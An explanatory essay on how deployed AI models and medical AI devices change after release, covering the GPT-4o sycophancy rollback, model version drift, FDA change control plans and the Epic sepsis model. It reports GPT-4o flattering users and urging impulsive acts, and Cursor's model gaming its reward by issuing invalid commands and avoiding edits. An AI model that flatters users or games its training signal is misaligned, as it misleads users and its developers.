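In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Unlike Composer 2, a new model that programmers could choose to try, the update changed a model people were already using. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### From release to withdrawal

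OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The company expected the April update to be subtle. It began the release on 24 April and finished the next day.

Users complained at once. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also acknowledged more worrying behaviour, saying that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

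Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This reduced the problem quickly because it required no new model. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included the one the company restored. OpenAI didn't go back any further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

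### How approval turns into flattery

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits the quirks of the people judging it instead of giving better answers.

It can arise without anyone asking for it. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Composer 2, and scores their answers using reward signals for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

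Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality but only 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. This invented example shows how a change in weighting can reverse what a model learns. A user also rates the answer within seconds, long before finding out whether the plan works. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

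In the longer account, published three days later, OpenAI was less certain about the cause. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The results generally looked good in offline tests, in which the model answered fixed sets of questions. They also looked good in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in this test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

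The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, but this fault put the user at risk.

The only objections came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

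Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the employees' account makes it less likely that the flattery surprised OpenAI.

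OpenAI had instructed the model in its guidelines not to be sycophantic, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. A simple test would be to present the same bad plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the model's verdicts. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had the knowledge and the means to prevent the release, and no supplier or customer could have done so.

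The damage is harder to establish. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April version was in use for only a few days, so it cannot have caused most of these cases, and the count does not prove that flattery caused the others. But Altman had received strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and had asked colleagues to investigate. OpenAI withdrew the update in April because users complained, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

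After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

Later models improved. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT by having another AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, then scored the replies. Harmful behaviours were about three times as common with GPT-4o as with its successor, GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that the later GPT-5.4 was sycophantic about 21% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo, the model that came before GPT-4o.

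### The same name, a different model

Businesses that build on a model have been dealing with such changes since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version nearly always answered that a number was not, so it was right about half the time.

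The June version had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to work through the problem step by step, which had raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in March. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same test over the same period, from 50% to 76%. A prompt that worked well for a business in March could therefore have stopped working by June, even if GPT-4 had not become worse in general.

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger change more recently, when they tested a GPT-5 model available to developers as gpt-5-chat-latest. In another team's tests in August 2025, harmful behaviours had been about ten times as common as helpful ones. By October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. The comparison rests on only 14 scenarios, and the change was an improvement, but a change for the worse would have been just as hard for a customer to foresee.

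### Pinned versions and forced retirement

Developers usually protect themselves by pinning a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, as they would pin a software package. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes a promise in Anthropic's documentation never to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name.

Faults in the systems that deliver a model's answers can still make those answers worse. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025, which made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse without any change that customers could see. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests.

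A pinned package can also stay on its owner's computer indefinitely, while a pinned model lasts only as long as the host keeps running it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, lets customers choose among three settings:

| Setting | When a new default version comes out | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of automatic upgrades | Nothing changes | The product stops getting answers |
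| Upgrade to each new default | The model changes automatically | The model moves to the current default |
| Upgrade at expiry | Nothing changes | The model changes automatically |

Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and advises customers to test their products with it. No setting lets a customer keep the old model permanently.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, but it gave only three for GPT-4o, announcing on 14 October 2026 that the model would shut down on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, so if the firm behind the triage assistant had fine-tuned GPT-4o, it would lose its own version on the same day. It could not easily fine-tune a replacement, because OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform on 6 January.

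People using ChatGPT directly have even less control. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

### Instructions from several organisations

A provider can change a product's behaviour without changing the model, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night, but such changes can also make the product worse. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep final responses under 100 words unless a task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. When users complained, the company ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. It now tests every change to Claude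 Code's system prompt more widely and removes lines one at a time to see what each does.

Anthropic could do this because it knew the whole prompt. Many products combine instructions from several organisations. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developer writes one set and the companies building on the model add their own, usually without seeing what the others wrote. The user typically sees none of it. In the triage assistant, the developer might tell the model to be brief and the fine-tuning firm might tell it to leave out uncertain details. Each instruction is reasonable, but together they could lead the model to omit a symptom from a patient's note.

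Neumann and colleagues also tested whether it matters where information about the user appears. They told six models who the user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, and asked them to describe various groups. In five of the six, the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when the information was in the system prompt. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information.

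The comparison is not quite fair, because the system prompt also contained an instruction to stay true to the user's identity, which the user's message lacked. Part of the difference may come from that instruction rather than from placing the text in the system prompt. But the comparison shows that a deployer can slant the answers with a sentence the user never sees.

### A new version every five hours

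OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o came months apart. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor has automated the process for its Composer models. Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' work with the current version and converts their reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests that the new version is not significantly worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the feedback is most useful for training the version that produced the answers.

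Cursor trains its model on what programmers do as well as what they say. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training led programmers to keep 2.28% more of the model's edits and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are better signals than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually tried to use it. They can still mislead, since people keep code with security holes they haven't noticed.

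The model also learned to score well without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures, and changed the scoring after noticing that the model was editing less and less.

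Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That is plausible for a programming tool that refuses to program, but less reassuring for flattery, which users reward. OpenAI took about two days to decide that its April update was a mistake. A model updated every five hours could go through nine new versions in that time, and a business building on it could not test each version before it arrived.

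### Who should answer for an update

One view is that whoever can release a change should answer for its effects, because that organisation chooses the timing, has both versions to compare and can reverse the change for everyone. The argument is strong for ChatGPT's users, who got the update directly from OpenAI, with no separate deployer who might have tested it first.

The reply is that a provider can't foresee every use of its model, while a deployer knows its own. Sheng and Lu (2026) give some support for this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied updates to small open models that usually raised average scores, and looked for questions that the old version had answered correctly and the new one got wrong. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth chose the howler monkey.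 On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each of five updates broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions. No single measurement reliably predicted which answers would break. An update that is better for most customers could therefore break something a hospital depends on.

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down what the model must do, test each kind of risk separately and block any update that falls short. Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in writing from hiding a decline in security. For example, a company that uses a model to generate code might require 95% of the database functions to pass their tests and allow no security failures.

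Their own trial shows how hard this is when the provider reveals little. They ran 25 prompts by hand on several Claude models, and a database function that passed every test one day failed a test the next day. They suspected an unannounced change, but the same model can also give different answers by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 study of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time for GPT-4 and 7.0% for GPT-3.5. A deployer has to measure this variation before it can attribute a difference to an update.

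Testing also takes time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a provider's update may force the maker of a regulated product to reassess it, even if the maker has changed none of its own code. Two weeks is unlikely to be enough for that, although regulators can approve some kinds of change in advance.

It therefore seems fair that the deployer's share of responsibility should depend on what the provider gives it. A deployer that gets a dated version, clear notice and several months of access to both models can reasonably be held responsible for whether the new one suits its patients or customers. If the provider changes the model without notice, it should be responsible for what breaks. A general fault such as flattery should remain the provider's responsibility in both cases, because one test before release would protect everyone downstream.

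Sheng and Lu also suggest sending the riskiest questions back to the old model. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies such as OpenAI don't give their customers, and it works only until the provider switches the old model off.

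## Systems approved to change: the FDA's change control plans

OpenAI could update GPT-4o without anyone's permission, but the maker of a medical device often needs permission to change it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device as it stands, and that a manufacturer generally has to make a further submission if it changes the device afterwards. This suits a hip implant better than software that learns. A manufacturer may want to retrain its model whenever it has enough new patient data, and each retraining can make the model better, worse, or better for some patients and worse for others. The manufacturer may leave an outdated model in use if every retraining needs a review, but without any reviews the product in the hospital may soon be very different from the one the FDA examined.

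In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the description together with the device. Congress authorised such plans in December 2022. Under that law, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with its authorised plan. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain, and the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and plans are optional.

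### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins by describing the proposed changes. The FDA recommends listing only a few, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind, to accept images from other makes of scanner, or to adapt the device to a particular group of the patients it already serves. The plan should also state how often the manufacturer expects to make changes, whether people or software will apply them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go.

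The next part of the plan is the protocol for making the changes, which covers data, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer has to keep its test data separate from its training data, because a model can score well on cases it was trained on. The manufacturer also sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version misses one and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about a change and monitor the device afterwards.

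The last part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of an intensive care alarm plans to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original catches 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new version catches at least 88%. A test result of 89.5%, give or take 1 point, would pass because even the low end of that range is above 88%, while 89%, give or take 1.5 points, would fail because the range extends down to 87.5%.

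If the manufacturer compared each new version only with the previous one, five updates could each lose 1.5 points and still pass, and the alarm would end up catching 82.5% of emergencies. To guard against this slow decline, the FDA recommends comparing every new version with both the original and the previous version.

### What has to stay the same

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In general it must also keep to the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised the device. The FDA's examples, all invented, show where the limits are:

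| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to give fewer false alarms | Claiming to predict an emergency before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on other phones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
| Feeding-tube checker for X-rays | Better detection, and more makes of X-ray machine | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |
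| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In the strictest example, the ventilator, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer could not follow the test method it had promised, so it lost the exemption. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, US law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

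### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it together with a plan for changing it, and the manufacturer has since updated it under that plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the rules for the update. One main part of the plan defines the permitted types of change, and the other sets out how to develop, test and control them.

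The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any subgroup of patients. The protocol also included update procedures, a section where the FDA expects a manufacturer to explain how it will inform users.

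These conditions are demanding for a single update, but over many updates the subgroup check could be weaker than the overall one, because it compares each version only with the version before it. Accuracy for a small group of patients could fall slightly with each update while the overall figures stayed on target.

Doctors can learn about a plan from the device's public summary, where the FDA recommends describing the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will hear about updates. The FDA also recommends stating on the label that the device has a plan and describing the changes made so far. The label should leave out changes that haven't been made yet, since a doctor might think the device already includes them.

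### Few devices have plans

Most manufacturers of AI devices have not used change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. IntuitionLabs repeats another firm's estimate of 10.2% for 2025, though the two counts may have used different methods. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, also found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use the plans. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

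A change control plan can save work on later updates, but preparing one can delay a product's launch and raise its initial cost, according to *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) by IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators. The forum suggests waiting until the first update to submit a plan. Some countries may not accept plans, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide might still have to submit the same change in those countries.

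Public summaries also leave out information outsiders need to judge an update. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, including those without plans, only 77 had summaries that gave the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and only 26 gave race or ethnicity. If a summary omits who was in the original test, a hospital can't tell whether a promise to maintain accuracy applies to its own patients.

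The pass marks usually concern accuracy, which is only a stand-in for patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that only three of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes. A plan can keep a device as accurate as it was when it was authorised, but for nearly all devices nobody has shown how much that accuracy helps patients.

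### When a good update upsets another company's alarm

A plan covers one manufacturer's device, while hospitals often connect several. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, an imaginary hospital links four AI systems from different vendors:

- A risk score estimates, before surgery, how likely a patient is to die or have a major complication.
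- An anaesthesia adviser suggests doses during the operation, and is more cautious with high-risk patients.
- A ward alarm watches for deterioration afterwards. It reacts to smaller changes in high-risk patients and larger ones in low-risk patients, so that nurses get fewer needless alerts.
- A bed planner uses the ward alarm's estimates to help decide who needs intensive care and who can go home.

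Under an approved plan, the vendor of the risk score retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the ward alarm's vendor tested its product with the old scores, so the alarm may now work less well even though nobody has changed it.

Suppose the ward alarm treats any risk above 10% as high. The old score gave a 79-year-old woman 12%, and the new one gives her 8%, which may well be more accurate. The alarm now treats her as low-risk and waits for a larger change in her vital signs before it alerts a nurse. The alarm's vendor chose that setting by studying patients who scored low under the old model, few of whom were as old as she is. If she deteriorates, the alert comes late, and the bed planner may already have moved her out of intensive care.

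The vendor of the risk score was the first to know about the change. It tested its own product properly, but it could also have counted how many patients would move from high to low risk and told its customers. The regulators' forum says an impact assessment may include risks to interoperability, meaning how well a device works with others. The FDA's guidance covers effects on the rest of the manufacturer's own device, which would not normally include a rival's alarm on another ward.

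The vendor of the ward alarm may not have heard about the update, because under the FDA's guidance notices go to users. But the vendor had chosen to rely on another company's score, so it should have checked that incoming scores still resembled those in its tests. Simple software could detect a fall in the share of patients with high scores from 30% to 20% in a week, without access to the other company's model.

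Only the hospital was sure to know how all four systems fitted together. It could have run the new score beside the old one for a few weeks and counted how many alarm settings would change. The hospital therefore had the best chance of preventing the harm, if the vendor warned it in advance and let it postpone the update. If the update arrived overnight without warning, most of the responsibility should fall on the vendor that sent it. In either case, the ward alarm's vendor should have monitored the alarm's inputs.

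EU law does not make clear who would be responsible in this invented case. Schnurr points out that each of the four systems may have changed too little to need a new assessment, although the risk from the combination has changed. The AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing on the help they will give the provider of a high-risk system that uses their components, but it contains little on how companies along the chain should tell each other about changes. The ward alarm's vendor may not even have a contract with the risk score's vendor, since the hospital connected the two systems.

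### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The AI Act takes an approach similar to the FDA's. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. A hiring tool that learns from each month's applications could therefore keep changing within limits that its provider had already assessed. These rules will apply from late 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system.

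The FDA and the EU differ mainly in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews every plan before a manufacturer can use it. In the EU, an independent body assesses the riskier medical devices, but the provider of a hiring tool normally does its own assessment, so it could write a permissive plan and approve it.

Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, since a broader one means fewer later changes will need a new assessment. He suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on the combined effect of small updates, so that they don't add up to a large unreviewed change, but warns that this would add to providers' costs. The check seems worth having at least for providers that assess themselves, since nobody else would have looked at the plan.

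### Does the manufacturer stay responsible?

The FDA does not review the finished update before it reaches patients, so a plan can look like a way for manufacturers to avoid scrutiny. The manufacturer must produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but it keeps this in its own files. If it later makes a new submission for the device, it should summarise the changes made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Careless or dishonest testing might therefore go unnoticed until an inspection or an injury reveals it.

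On the other hand, the manufacturer can hardly claim that it had no duty to test or that no one could have defined failure in advance, because it wrote the pass marks itself and the FDA has a copy. OpenAI had no such pass marks when deciding whether its testers' unease about GPT-4o was a reason to stop the release.

US law also prevents unreviewed changes from becoming a standard for other companies. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, and about 96% had come through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older product has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

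A narrow plan with numerical limits keeps responsibility with the manufacturer and arguably makes it clearer. A vague plan would weaken that responsibility, and the FDA's main protection against this is to refuse such plans. The agency could improve matters by requiring manufacturers to publish test results after each update, including results for subgroups. Hospitals could then check for a gradual decline in performance themselves, though they would also need to watch for decline that occurs without any change to the model.

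Plans work less well when another company controls the change. The firm that built the triage assistant could promise to retrain it only on certain data and test it in a certain way, but it could not describe the next version of the base model, which that model's developer may not have designed yet, or stop the developer from switching off the old one. The firm's plan could include a move to a new base model, with strict tests, but the FDA might find that too vague to approve. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release.

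## A changed setting: the Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Even if nobody changes a model, it can become less reliable when the hospital around it changes. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use. One well-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software. The original version used a fixed formula, but its performance could still shift without the kind of update a vendor makes under an approved plan.

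### An alarm that came with the records

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. Every 15 minutes, Epic's model used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

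The model came with Epic's record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article by the University of Michigan institute IHPI. The software already held the patients' data and could show alarms on screens nurses were using anyway. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had published a test of it.

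Epic recommended a range of alarm thresholds, and each hospital chose its own. A low threshold catches more cases but gives more false alarms. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan health system's committee on such tools, explained in IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Michigan used 6 on its wards and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. The number of patients missed therefore depended on both Epic's formula and the hospital's threshold.

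### What Michigan found

Singh's team published the first independent test in 2021, as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. With the threshold at 6, the published figures give these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
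| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alarm in only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised no alarm in most of the stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%, but the other 17% came to more than 6,000 false alarms. Only 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case.

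The Michigan team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Singh told IHPI that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. He said it had also dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Michigan used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it didn't use the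 definition that mattered to patients.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic told Jercich that the study's set-up was hypothetical and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But Michigan did use 6 on its wards, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases. It also could not have improved the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

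The company had a better argument about the patients whom clinicians were slow to treat, because the model flagged about a fifth of them. In the study, the model raised an alarm in 183 stays with sepsis in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics. That is 7% of all sepsis cases, but the total includes many patients who were treated in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients whom the model missed still got timely antibiotics. Counting the 183, treatment was therefore late in roughly 870 cases. However, the model flagged 38 stays in total for each of those 183.

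Epic also denied that the model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes Epic's statement that customers could see the full formula and accuracy figures. Customers could therefore have learned how Epic had tested the model, but only a test on their own patients would have shown how well it worked for them. Epic could have arranged such tests at more hospitals before selling the model widely, and a large university hospital could have run one before turning on the alarms.

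Researchers and journalists held Epic to account, and in 2022 the company released a second version that addressed some of their criticisms. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the cases:

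| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but about three-quarters or more of its alarms were still false. The thresholds also varied so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

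Even 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the alarm caught. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught only about 42% of cases.

The definition of sepsis still affects the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Of the same 198,494 visits, 5,832 met one common definition of sepsis and 2,366 met another. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions could both report honest figures and disagree about whether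 the model works.

It is also unclear whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They warn that staff who look harder for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, had the new one.

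### The same model with fewer cases to find

Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 stays a year and use the original model, with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. The only difference is that sepsis is half as common at the second hospital:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 700 (7%) | 350 (3.5%) |
| Correct alarms (33% of those) | 231 | 116 |
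| False alarms (17% of the other stays) | 1,581 | 1,640 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | Under 7% |

A nurse at the first hospital sees about seven false alarms for each correct one, and a nurse at the second sees 14. The second nurse has more reason to ignore the alarms, although the model is identical and makes errors at the same rates. The number of false alarms for each correct one can also rise within a single hospital if it opens a clinic for minor injuries or closes its cancer ward.

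In practice the error rates also change from place to place, sometimes in the opposite direction. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that across nine hospitals the original model performed worse where sepsis and cancer were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients. MetroHealth had the least sepsis of the four systems that tested the second version, but a larger share of its alarms were correct than at Michigan. A hospital therefore can't predict the model's performance from its sepsis rate alone.

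### Changes in patients, records and behaviour

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the original model's alarms in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. But daily alarms rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered an alarm rose from 9% to 21%.

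Part of that increase came from the fall in patient numbers. If the only change had been that the hospitals sent home patients who never set off alarms, the same 953 alarms among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest must have come from sicker patients, or from the model mistaking COVID-19 for bacterial infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the pandemic changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, but the alarm study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alarms may have been correct. Nurses at Michigan noticed the problem first, and the hospital paused the alarms in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

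Patients and their care can also change too slowly for anyone to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010, and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

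A change in how hospitals record cases alters the data even when the patients stay the same. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* reports that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight when Medicare, the US health programme for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. The recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. A change in what hospitals wrote down is a much more likely explanation than a sudden epidemic of milder sepsis. In another case, a model for predicting deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the hospital switched record software, because the new program stored the same measurements slightly differently.

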